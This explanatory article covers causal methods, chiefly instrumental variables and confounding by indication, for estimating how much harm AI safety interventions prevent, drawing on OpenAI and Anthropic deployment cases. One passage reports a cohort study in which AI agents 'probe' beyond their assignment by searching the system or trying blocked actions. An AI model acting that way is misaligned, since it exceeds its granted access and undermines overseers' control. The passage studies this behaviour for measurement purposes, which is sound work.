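# Instrumental and proxy variables for measuring safety interventions from deployment logs with partly unrecorded rollouts

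## Why can deployment logs mislead about a safety intervention?

A deployment log records the prompts people typed into an AI system in real use, the outputs they got back, the times, the accounts and some of the settings. A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to reduce harmful outputs. An output counts as harmful if a human or automatic grader judges that it breaks a stated policy. The intervention may be a new filter, a retrained model, a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation) or a router that passes certain conversations to a more careful model. Developers want to know how much harm a change prevented, and the log is often their only evidence.

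The simplest way to estimate an intervention's effect is to compare the harm rate in conversations that received it with the rate in those that did not. This is sound if the intervention was assigned at random. In most rollouts, the process that decides which conversations receive the intervention, called the rollout assignment, instead depends on something like a classifier's output, the user's subscription, or the user's choice of model. If it depends on something that also affects harm, the comparison mixes the intervention's effect with existing differences between the groups, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

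Epidemiologists and economists have long faced the same difficulty in studies of patients and workers. Two families of methods address it when the log doesn't record the confounder. Instrumental variable methods use a variable that shifts assignment and has no other connection with harm. Proximal inference, the proxy-variable method, uses recorded variables that are related to the confounder. Both start from an exact definition of the effect.

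### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Let D equal 1 if a conversation received the intervention and 0 if it did not, and let Y equal 1 if the conversation contained a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Each conversation has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. The effect on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes because each conversation either receives the intervention or does not. The usual target is therefore the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all conversations. This is the change in the harm rate if every conversation rather than none received the intervention.

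Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply this notation to decisions about language models. One of their cases is a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model then looks worse in the log than it is, because it faced harder questions. A little algebra shows where the error comes from:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + { E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] }

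The left side is the difference that an analyst can compute from the log. The first term on the right is the real effect among conversations that received the intervention. The term in braces is the difference in harm that would have existed between the two groups if neither had received it. Assigning the intervention by coin flip makes this term zero on average, but it is generally nonzero when there is a hidden confounder U, an unrecorded cause of both assignment and harm.

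Users as well as developers can introduce confounding. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies logs in which users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. A programmer with a difficult repository may choose a different assistant and see more of its patches fail. In each case, the user's preference or the task's difficulty affects both the choice of model and the score.

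### The next output and the user's later behaviour

The definition of "harm" also needs a time span. One can hold a conversation fixed up to some point, change the model, and measure harm in the next output, over the rest of the conversation, or over the following month. The results can differ a lot because the longer spans include the user's reaction. For example, if a filter cuts the chance of a harmful answer to a certain request from 10% to 5%, but leads everyone who doesn't get the answer to try once more with the same 5% chance, the chance over both attempts is 9.75%. The filter then halves the chance of harm in the next output but barely reduces it over the session.

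Confounding works differently in single responses and in longer exchanges. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the user's hidden state has no influence on the output once the context and the model are fixed. This is plausible for a single response from a stateless system, because the user can affect the output only through the input. A log that held the entire input would therefore capture everything about the user that could shape the response, though the analyst would still need similar inputs with and without the intervention. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the assumption fails in repeated or adaptive exchanges. A user with a harmful purpose keeps trying, and the record at the moment of assignment doesn't include those later messages. Adjusting for them afterwards would remove some of the effect under study, because they are partly consequences of the intervention.

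### Three gaps in the record

A log may not record why an intervention was applied, whether it was applied, or what else changed with it. These gaps need different fixes, and one log may have all three.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) adds a plan to give a more protected version to users whom the system predicts are under 18 or whose age it cannot estimate with confidence. If a log records the model's name but not the distress signal or the age estimate, it doesn't show why the assignment was made.

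A rise in harm can itself prompt an intervention. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A before-and-after comparison around such a rollback necessarily starts from a period when flags were unusually high. If part of the rise was chance, some of the later fall would have happened without the rollback. The rules that determine which model a user gets also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had removed the automatic model router for free users and those on its $5 plan, so account type also affects which model answers.

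It can be hard to establish whether the intervention was in force. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the safety routing works message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. One model name per conversation is therefore too coarse to show which messages were routed. A setting can also change while its label stays the same. According to the same release notes, OpenAI unintentionally lowered GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February, so the label meant less thinking for more than three weeks.

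The remaining problem is that other things may have changed at the same time as the intervention. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases with enough dates to judge how serious this is.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that ChatGPT's responses to people in distress fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often, depending on the domain. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The table shows these reductions alongside how rare the conversations are and the results of automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per domain.

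| Domain | Users per week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Test responses that met the standard, old and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related emergencies | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, then 97% |

When real cases make up only 0.01% of messages, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand produces about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Even clinicians rating the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also reports the falls in undesired responses as relative changes, without the underlying rates in real use, so a reader cannot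 convert them into an average effect in percentage points.

The size of a measured improvement also depends on the baseline. The 80% fall in responses that encourage emotional reliance was measured from the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe that version as an update that made the default personality "warmer and more familiar", after users had complained of a reserved tone. OpenAI's internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, but the fall might still have been different if measured from the version before the update.

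OpenAI made several changes between the two measurements, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. It retrained the default model, began to reroute sensitive conversations from other models, introduced parental controls on 29 September, and expanded access to crisis hotlines on a date that its report does not give. On 3 October it began to release the retrained model and announced a new routing rule. The router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. Under the new rule, it would send them to the updated GPT-5 Instant for people using the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. The mix of conversations reaching Instant therefore changed along with the model, so comparing Instant in August with Instant in October compares two different populations. The October population probably has more people in distress, which would make the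 new model look worse than it is. Pooling all the models avoids this problem, but the result then measures the combined effect of the model and the router.

The best evidence for the effect of the new model alone is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the August and October models on the same test sets, so routing, hotlines and users' moods cannot account for the difference. The share of responses free of disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. It rose less for requests for self-harm instructions, from 80.5% to 89.0%, and fell slightly on extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the old model's low scores are partly due to that selection. As OpenAI warns, the sizes of these changes do not carry over to ordinary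 traffic.

The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is an older model, so their ratings don't measure what changed after August.

The new model probably helped. Results on fixed prompts moved in the same direction as the figures from real use, and a fall by a factor of three to five is large. The size matters because harm rates also fluctuate on their own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that they often vary more within one deployment than between successive ones, though prompt updates confound that comparison too. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 65% or 80% fall was due to the model. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to the additional safeguards and the improved model together, without trying to separate their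 effects.

### Three changes on three schedules at Anthropic

OpenAI's changes mostly pushed in the same direction. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, describes changes that all made Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, worse. Anthropic had trouble finding these changes in its own data. The outcome was the quality of the assistant's work rather than harm, but the attribution problem is the same.

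On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which removed the assistant's record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew on 20 April. The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the instruction also affected Opus 4.7.

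These dates leave few clean comparisons. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active from 10 to 16 April. The brevity instruction then arrived on the day Opus 4.7 launched, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new prompt with that of the new model. Because each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

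Within each slice, the affected users were not a random sample either. People could switch back from medium effort to high, but most did not. Those who did may well have had harder problems, so comparing medium with high in the log could mean comparing easier work with harder work. The bug affected only sessions that had gone stale, which are plausibly the long projects. Anthropic also had difficulty establishing what was running. An internal experiment with message queuing and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

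Engineers finally traced the problem to the brevity instruction through an ablation, a test in which they remove one line of the prompt and leave the rest alone. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place. This is good evidence of the line's effect on that evaluation, but it does not measure the effect on users, whose tasks were different and who could respond to a bad answer by asking again.

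### Confounding by indication

Even if a developer knows exactly which changes were made and which conversations received each one, not knowing why those conversations received them is enough to bias the comparison. The most common form of this problem is known in medicine as confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, defines it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, is itself associated with the outcome. Doctors give strong drugs to very sick patients, who are more likely to die, so the drugs look dangerous. Similarly, a router that sends risky conversations to a safer model makes that model look less safe than it is.

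An invented example, which will return in later sections, shows how far this can go. A chat service introduces a safety intervention. The hidden confounder U is risky intent, present in 20% of conversations. Without the intervention, 10% of risky conversations and 1% of ordinary ones contain a harmful output. With it, the rates are 5% and 0.5%. The intervention thus halves harm in both groups, and the average effect is

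0.2 × (5 − 10) + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = −1.4 percentage points,

a fall from 2.8% if no one received the intervention to 1.4% if everyone did. The service's routing rules and its users' choices bring the intervention to 70% of risky conversations and 30% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, this is the result:

| | Risky intent | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the intervention | 14,000 | 24,000 | 38,000 |
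| of which harmful | 700 | 120 | 820 (2.16%) |
| Without the intervention | 6,000 | 56,000 | 62,000 |
| of which harmful | 600 | 560 | 1,160 (1.87%) |

The log contains only the totals in the right-hand column, where the harm rate is 0.29 percentage points higher with the intervention than without it. A manager who saw only these totals might well switch the intervention off. The rate is higher because 37% of the conversations with the intervention are risky, compared with 10% of those without it. The conversations that received the intervention would have had a harm rate of 4.32% without it, so it lowered their rate by 2.16 points. The other group had a rate of only 1.87%, so the term in braces in the earlier equation is 4.32 − 1.87 = 2.45 points. Adding −2.16 and 2.45 gives the misleading difference of 0.29 points.

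A larger log makes the analyst more certain of an answer with the wrong sign. The 95% confidence interval around the gap runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.47 points with 100,000 conversations and from 0.23 to 0.34 with a million.

### Why recorded covariates do not cure it

The standard remedy is to adjust for covariates, which are whatever the log records about each conversation before the intervention, such as topic, language or account age. The analyst compares conversations with and without the intervention that have similar covariates, then averages over the groups. In the example, adjusting for U itself would give exactly −1.4, but the log contains at best something that resembles U.

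Suppose the log includes a flag from a classifier that fires on 60% of risky conversations and 10% of ordinary ones, and that the flag is otherwise unrelated to assignment and harm. Comparing only conversations with the same flag status gives an adjusted effect of −0.09 points, which now has the correct sign but misses about 94% of the true effect. A better flag, which fires on 90% of risky conversations and 5% of ordinary ones, gives −0.78 points, a little over half the true effect. Both estimates are biased because risky conversations within each group are still more likely to receive the intervention, and collecting more data doesn't remove this bias.

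Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated the medical version with patients on breathing machines and a treatment that had no effect but went more often to the sickest. They then adjusted for risk using scores of varying accuracy, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than a patient who lived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In their milder scenario, high-risk patients were about twice as likely as low-risk ones to get the treatment, a little less than the imbalance in the chat example. With an AUROC of 0.70, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found a statistically significant harm from the treatment, and all of the studies of 10,000 patients did.

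A score of 0.76 generally gave protection in that population. But large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85 when most patients faced little danger and a few faced a great deal. A chat log looks more like this second case because it has many harmless conversations and few risky ones, so a reasonably accurate classifier doesn't guarantee protection. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and logged context is enough in routing data.

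Careful study design can reduce confounding by indication before any adjustment. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* notes that this confounding may be a greater concern when researchers compare a drug with no treatment than when they compare it with another drug, since both drugs go to people who need treatment. A developer could similarly compare two safer models among conversations that the router had picked out. This would show which model is better for those conversations, but not how much harm the routing prevents. Any remaining adjustment rests on assumptions that the developer cannot verify from the data.

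A cohort study from November 2026, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026), is an unusually clean case because its record has almost no other gaps. It followed 200 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The agents ran on nine models, and each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a standard environment that logged every command. The exposure, "curiosity", meant opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need. The outcome, "probing", meant going beyond the assignment, for instance by searching the system or trying a blocked action. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 task runs and probing in 18%.

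After Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the underlying model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in the task as for agents that had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). They estimate that, if curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events (interval 5% to 38%). They mention limiting which files an agent can open as a possible measure.

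The estimate of a quarter assumes that opening spare files causes agents to probe the system. But nobody assigned agents to open those files. Each agent kept a notebook of earlier tasks, and its notes or its early reading of the instructions could have led it both to open spare files and to search the system. Model, task and command number do not capture such a cause. Agents on the same model do behave differently. In a companion cohort of 106 agents, pairs on the same model and the same task split into one right and one wrong answer 19% of the time. Jiang and Colditz accept that unmeasured confounding remains possible and that their data alone cannot test for it. If some shared cause lies behind both behaviours, locking every spare file could prevent much less than a quarter of the probing.

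## How does an instrumental variable recover an effect when the reasons for assignment are hidden?

An analyst who cannot see why conversations received an intervention may still find one influence on assignment that is unrelated to the people involved. Economists found a well-known example in the Vietnam draft. Men who served differed from men who did not in health, schooling and much else, so comparing the two groups' later earnings mixes the effect of service with those differences. But the US government drafted men partly by lottery numbers, which it assigned randomly to dates of birth. A man's number changed his chance of serving and was unrelated to his health or schooling. If men whose numbers made them more likely to be drafted later earned less on average, and the number could affect earnings only through service, then service caused the difference.

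The lottery number is an instrument, written Z. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, use the lottery to illustrate the theorem behind most modern work with instruments. The theorem shows how to recover the effect of a treatment without measuring the hidden confounder, but only for the people whose treatment the instrument changes.

Suppose the developer of the chat service introduced earlier turns the safety intervention on by default in a random half of conversations and off by default in the rest. The router and the users can override the default in either direction, for reasons the log doesn't record. Z is 1 when the default is on and 0 when it is off. Real rollouts may not be this simple.

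### Four conditions

Each conversation has two potential uptakes. D(1) is 1 if the conversation would receive the intervention with the default on, and D(0) is 1 if it would receive it with the default off. Let Y(z, d) be the harm that would occur with default z and intervention status d. The method needs four conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the share of conversations that receive the intervention, so E[D | Z=1] ≠ E[D | Z=0]. This change is the first stage.
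- Independence: the instrument shares no causes with uptake or harm, so Z is independent of D(0), D(1) and every Y(z, d).
- Exclusion: the instrument affects harm only through the intervention, so Y(1, d) = Y(0, d), which one can then write simply as Y(d).
- Monotonicity: the instrument never pushes a conversation away from the intervention, so D(1) ≥ D(0) for every conversation.

An analyst can check relevance directly in the log. The other three assumptions need an argument about how the rollout worked, although the data can sometimes show that one is violated.

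Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; journal version 1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, treat independence and exclusion as separate conditions, though people easily confuse them. A random default guarantees independence. But if the service also showed a misuse notice wherever the default was on, the notice might lead some users to drop a harmful request whether or not the filter was running, and exclusion would then fail. Angrist (2014), in the lecture slides *Instrumental Variables (Take 2)*, remarks that exclusion is, or should be, the more controversial of the two.

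Monotonicity can fail even when the other assumptions hold. Imbens and Angrist imagine two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, with chance deciding which official an applicant meets. The second official accepts more people overall. Monotonicity requires that the second official would accept every applicant the first would accept, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. The same problem arises with two versions of a routing classifier, because the new version may route more conversations in total but fail to route some that the old one did.

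One case's instrument must also not affect another case's treatment or outcome, a background requirement that Pu and Zhang (2020) list in *Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable*. This fails when a user encounters the filter in one conversation and rewords the request in the next. Setting the default once per user and treating the user as the unit of analysis removes this particular problem.

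### From two differences to one effect

Under monotonicity, there are three types of conversation. Always-takers receive the intervention whether the default is on or off, never-takers receive it in neither case, and compliers receive it only when the default is on. Monotonicity rules out a fourth type, defiers, which would receive it only when the default is off.

The derivation starts from an identity. Whatever happens to a conversation, its harm equals Y(0) if it goes untreated, plus the effect if it is treated:

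Y = Y(0) + D × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Exclusion allows this form, because the default appears nowhere in it except through D. Now take the average where the default is on and subtract the average where it is off. By independence, the two groups have the same mix of conversations, so Y(0) averages to the same value in both and cancels. Any hidden confounder, such as risky intent, influences harm in both groups alike and cancels with it. What remains is

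E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[ (D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ].

The factor D(1) − D(0) is zero for always-takers and never-takers, whose treatment doesn't respond to the default. It is 1 for compliers. The right side is therefore the share of compliers multiplied by the average effect among compliers. The same subtraction applied to uptake gives

E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0] = E[D(1) − D(0)],

which is the share of compliers alone. Dividing the first difference by the second removes the share:

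(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers].

The left side is the Wald ratio, the change in harm divided by the change in uptake. The right side is the complier effect, also called the local average treatment effect (LATE).

A police experiment in Minneapolis, which Angrist reanalyses in the slides, illustrates the correction for confounding by indication. Officers attending domestic violence incidents were randomly instructed to arrest the suspect, advise the couple or separate them. They followed the instruction to arrest in 99% of cases, but made an arrest in about a fifth of the cases where they were told to advise or separate. If officers arrested the more dangerous suspects against instructions, arrest looks worse than it is and leniency looks better. Suspects whom officers treated leniently had a failure rate 8.7 percentage points higher than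 those they arrested. The instruction to be lenient raised failures by 11.4 points and actual leniency by 78.6 points, so the Wald ratio is 11.4 / 0.786 = 14.5 points. The increase from 8.7 to 14.5 is in the expected direction, but the experiment had only 314 cases and the standard errors are 4.4 and 6.0 points, so chance could account for much of it.

Without monotonicity, the ratio may not equal the average effect among compliers. D(1) − D(0) is −1 for defiers, so their effect is subtracted, and de Chaisemartin (2017) warns that the resulting weighted difference could be very misleading. Suppose compliers made up 46% of conversations and the intervention lowered their harm by 1 point, while defiers made up 10% and it lowered theirs by 4.6 points. The change in harm would be 0.46 × (−1) − 0.10 × (−4.6) = 0. The analyst would conclude the intervention did nothing, although it helped both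 groups.

### The chat service, and who its compliers are

Let the default raise uptake from 60% to 80% among risky conversations and from 10% to 50% among ordinary ones. The router already catches most risky conversations, so the default matters less for them. With half of the 100,000 conversations on each setting, overall uptake is the same as before, 70% of risky and 30% of ordinary conversations, and the log now contains the following:

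| | Default off | Default on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 | |
| With the intervention | 10,000 (20%) | 28,000 (56%) | +36 points |
| Harmful | 1,080 (2.16%) | 900 (1.80%) | −0.36 points |

The Wald ratio is −0.36 / 0.36 = −1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to −0.5. The plain comparison of the same conversations gave +0.29 points, which has the wrong sign. Using the instrument corrects the sign, but the interval is almost three times as wide.

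The true average effect is −1.4 points, though, and the gap between −1.0 and −1.4 isn't sampling error. It comes from the kinds of conversation that respond to the default:

| Type | Share of all conversations | Risky share within type | Harm without intervention | Harm with it | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 60% | 6.4% | 3.2% | −3.2 |
| Compliers | 36% | 11% | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 |
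| Never-takers | 44% | 9% | 1.8% | 0.9% | −0.9 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 2.8% | 1.4% | −1.4 |

Only 11% of compliers are risky, compared with 20% of all conversations. The intervention prevents ten times as many harmful outputs per risky conversation as per ordinary conversation, so its average effect is small in a group with few risky conversations. The intervention does the most good among always-takers, but they contribute nothing to the Wald ratio because they receive the intervention under either setting of the instrument.

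An analyst could not build this whole table from the log, but could reconstruct parts of it. The same kind of subtraction gives the harm rate among compliers with and without the intervention. When the default is turned on, conversations that are both treated and harmful rise from 0.64% to 1.00% of the total. Dividing that 0.36-point rise by the compliers' 36% share of conversations gives a harm rate of 1.0% among treated compliers. Conversations that are untreated and harmful fall from 1.52% to 0.80% of the total, and dividing that 0.72-point fall by the same share gives 2.0% among untreated compliers.

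An analyst can also describe the compliers by any recorded trait. According to Angrist's slides, the frequency of a trait among compliers, relative to its frequency overall, equals the first stage among cases with the trait divided by the overall first stage. The weaker classifier flag from the earlier example fires on 60% of risky conversations and 10% of ordinary ones. The first stage is 28 points among flagged conversations and 36 points overall, a ratio of 0.78. Flagged conversations are 20% of the total but only 15.6% of compliers, so the analyst would know that the compliers are less risky than average, though not by how much.

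Two valid instruments can therefore give different estimates of the same treatment's effect. The slides compare two instruments for having a third child in a study of mothers' employment. One is having twins at the second birth, and the other is having two first children of the same sex, which prompts some parents to try again. Compliers for the twins instrument are 1.14 times as likely as mothers overall to be college graduates, while compliers for the same-sex instrument are 0.70 times as likely. More educated mothers cut back their work less after another child, which helps explain why the twins instrument gives smaller estimates.

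Whether the complier effect is useful depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know the effect of turning the default on for everyone needs only the change in harm between the two settings, −0.36 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, and it requires neither exclusion nor monotonicity. A developer who might offer stronger inducements has some use for the complier effect, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimation of local treatment effects under the binary instrumental variable model*. If nobody could get the intervention with the default off, there would be no always-takers, so everyone who received it would be a complier and the Wald ratio would equal the effect among the treated. A developer considering removing the override altogether needs the average effect, which the four conditions are not enough to identify.

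### What it would take to get the average effect

The relation between the two effects is exact in the example. Write f(U) for the first stage among conversations with intent U, and e(U) for the intervention's average effect among them. Then

Wald ratio = average effect + Cov[f(U), e(U)] / E[f(U)].

The first stage is 0.2 for risky conversations and 0.4 for ordinary ones, and the effects are −5 and −0.5 points, respectively. The covariance between the first stage and the effect is 0.144. Dividing it by the average first stage, 0.36, gives 0.4, which is the gap between the average effect of −1.4 points and the instrumental variable estimate of −1.0.

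The gap disappears if the intervention has the same effect in percentage points at every level of intent, or if the instrument shifts uptake equally at every level. Wang and colleagues call these homogeneity assumptions untestable because they concern a variable that nobody recorded. Neither is very plausible for safety interventions. A 1% chance of harm in an ordinary conversation cannot fall by 5 points, so equal effects are almost impossible when baseline risks differ widely. Equal shifts in uptake are hardly more plausible where a router already treats the risky conversations.

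An equal relative effect is easier to believe. Wang and colleagues also study the ratio of harm with the intervention to harm without it among compliers, which is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5 here. If the intervention halves harm in every group, the analyst can calculate how much harm would have occurred without it. With the default off, 0.64% of conversations are treated and harmful. Without the intervention, this would have been 1.28%. Adding the 1.52% that are untreated and harmful gives a harm rate of 2.80% if no one received the intervention. If everyone received it, the rate would be half that, or 1.40%. The average effect is therefore −1.4 points, which is correct.

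The calculation is correct because the invented intervention halves harm everywhere. A real filter may stop careless requests but do little against determined users, who are common among the always-takers. The calculation would then overstate the filter's benefit. The log can't be used to check for this, because every always-taker in it received the intervention.

### Bounds without the extra assumption

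The alternative is to assume nothing about the effect on always-takers and never-takers, and compute the range of possible average effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Balke-Pearl bounds give this range. They require relevance, independence and exclusion, but not monotonicity. When the data are compatible with monotonicity, as they are here, one can derive the bounds from the three types.

Consider harm if everyone received the intervention. The log with the default on shows what happens to treated always-takers and compliers, who contribute 1.0 point to the overall harm rate. The remaining 44% are never-takers, and nobody has seen them treated. Their harm rate under the intervention could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 1.0% and 45.0%. Next consider harm if no one received it. Untreated compliers and never-takers contribute 1.52 points, and the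 20% who are always-takers could add anything from 0 to 20, so the rate lies between 1.52% and 21.52%. Combining the extremes gives

1.0 − 21.52 = −20.5 points and 45.0 − 1.52 = +43.5 points.

The interval contains the true value of −1.4. It is 64 points wide because 64% of conversations are unaffected by the default, and a larger log would not narrow it. Pu and Zhang stress that a confidence interval, by contrast, narrows to a point as data accumulate.

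For rare harms, such bounds are nearly useless without further assumptions. The total harm rate is about 2%, yet the upper bound allows for every never-taker producing a harmful output if treated, which is implausible. Mild assumptions narrow the bounds considerably. If the intervention never makes a harmless conversation harmful, the upper bound falls from +43.5 to −0.36 points. If, in addition, no more than 10% of always-takers would have produced harm without the intervention, the lower bound rises from −20.5 to −2.5 points. The resulting interval is narrow enough to support a decision. The first assumption needs justifying in each case, because a safety intervention can create harm in one area while reducing it in others. OpenAI's retrained model from October 2025, for example, scored slightly worse than its predecessor on extremism.

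### Two-stage least squares with covariates

So far the default has been random across all conversations. Developers often randomise within groups at different rates, say half of free accounts and a tenth of paid ones. If paid users also differ from free users in how often they cause harm, independence holds only among accounts of the same kind, and the analyst has to adjust for the covariates X.

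The usual tool is two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts uptake from the instrument and the covariates:

D = a + πZ + δ′X + error.

The second regresses harm on the predicted uptake D̂ and the same covariates:

Y = c + βD̂ + γ′X + error.

Actual uptake D depends partly on hidden intent, but predicted uptake D̂ varies only with the instrument Z and the covariates X. The second regression holds X fixed, so only the variation in D̂ due to Z is left to estimate β. With a binary instrument and no covariates, the estimate of β equals the Wald ratio.

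With covariates, β may average the group effects with unexpected weights. Let group j make up a share p of conversations, with first stage π and complier effect τ. The population complier effect weights each τ by p × π, the group's share of compliers. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026) show in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that two-stage least squares multiplies this weight by the variance of Z within the group, which is largest where the instrument is on half the time. A variant that lets the first stage differ by group multiplies the weight by π again.

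They demonstrate the consequences with data from Oregon, which held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In the full sample of 23,441 people, all three weightings give about one extra outpatient visit in six months. Among three-person households, the complier effect is 4.0 visits, while ordinary two-stage least squares gives 2.8 and the variant gives 2.3. That group has only 58 people, so these figures are not useful evidence about Medicaid, but they show how much the weighting alone can change an estimate.

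The problem is worse when the regression gets the relation between instrument and covariates wrong. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?*, prove that β is a sensible average of complier effects only if a linear function of the covariates gives the true probability of Z=1 in every group. Otherwise the estimate again includes effects for always-takers or never-takers, some with negative weight. In their numerical illustration, the instrument is on for 80% of cases at the low and high values of a covariate and 40% at the middle value. A straight line captures none of this pattern, and β becomes 9/7 of the complier effect minus 2/7 of the always-taker effect. With the chat service's effects of −1.0 for compliers and −3.2 for always-takers, β would be −0.37 points, little more than a third of the complier effect.

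Including a separate indicator for every combination of covariates guarantees the condition. Of the 99 economics papers with covariates that Blandhol and colleagues surveyed, only one used such specifications throughout. Boot and Nibbering (2024), in *Inference on LATEs with covariates*, find that if the analyst also gives each cell its own first stage, the many small cells act as many weak instruments and severely bias the estimate. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) shows that without separate first stages, negative weights can arise if the instrument raises uptake in some groups and lowers it in others.

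Słoczyński and colleagues recommend estimating the complier effect directly, by dividing the average effect of Z on harm by the average effect of Z on uptake. One way to estimate each average effect is to weight every conversation by the inverse of its probability of receiving the value of Z it received. In most economic studies, researchers have to estimate these probabilities. A developer who set and recorded the randomisation rates already knows them, so this is probably the better default for deployment logs.

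### Weak instruments

The Wald ratio divides by the first stage. When the first stage is small relative to its sampling error, the ratio varies widely from sample to sample, its average shifts towards the confounded comparison, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

The standard diagnostic for a weak instrument is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, F is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, then squared. In the Minneapolis experiment it is (0.786 / 0.043)², or about 334. By the traditional rule, which *Weak Instrumental Variables (2021)* traces to Staiger and Stock in 1997, an instrument is weak if F is below 10.

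The F threshold of 10 is too lenient to ensure that a 5% test has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, calculate that with one instrument and the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, F has to exceed 104.7. An analyst who keeps the threshold of 10 has to raise the cut-off to 3.43. They applied these corrections to 57 papers from the *American Economic Review*, and at least half of the results that had passed the old rule lost their statistical significance. Their "tF" procedure, in which the cut-off falls gradually as F rises, preserves almost four-fifths of the significant results.

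Anderson-Rubin intervals avoid the division, and Lee and colleagues note that they remain valid however weak the instrument is. To test a candidate effect b, the analyst subtracts b × D from each outcome and checks whether the remainder has the same mean on both settings of the instrument. If b is the true effect, the subtraction removes the instrument's entire effect on harm, so the two means should be equal. The interval contains every value of b that passes this test.

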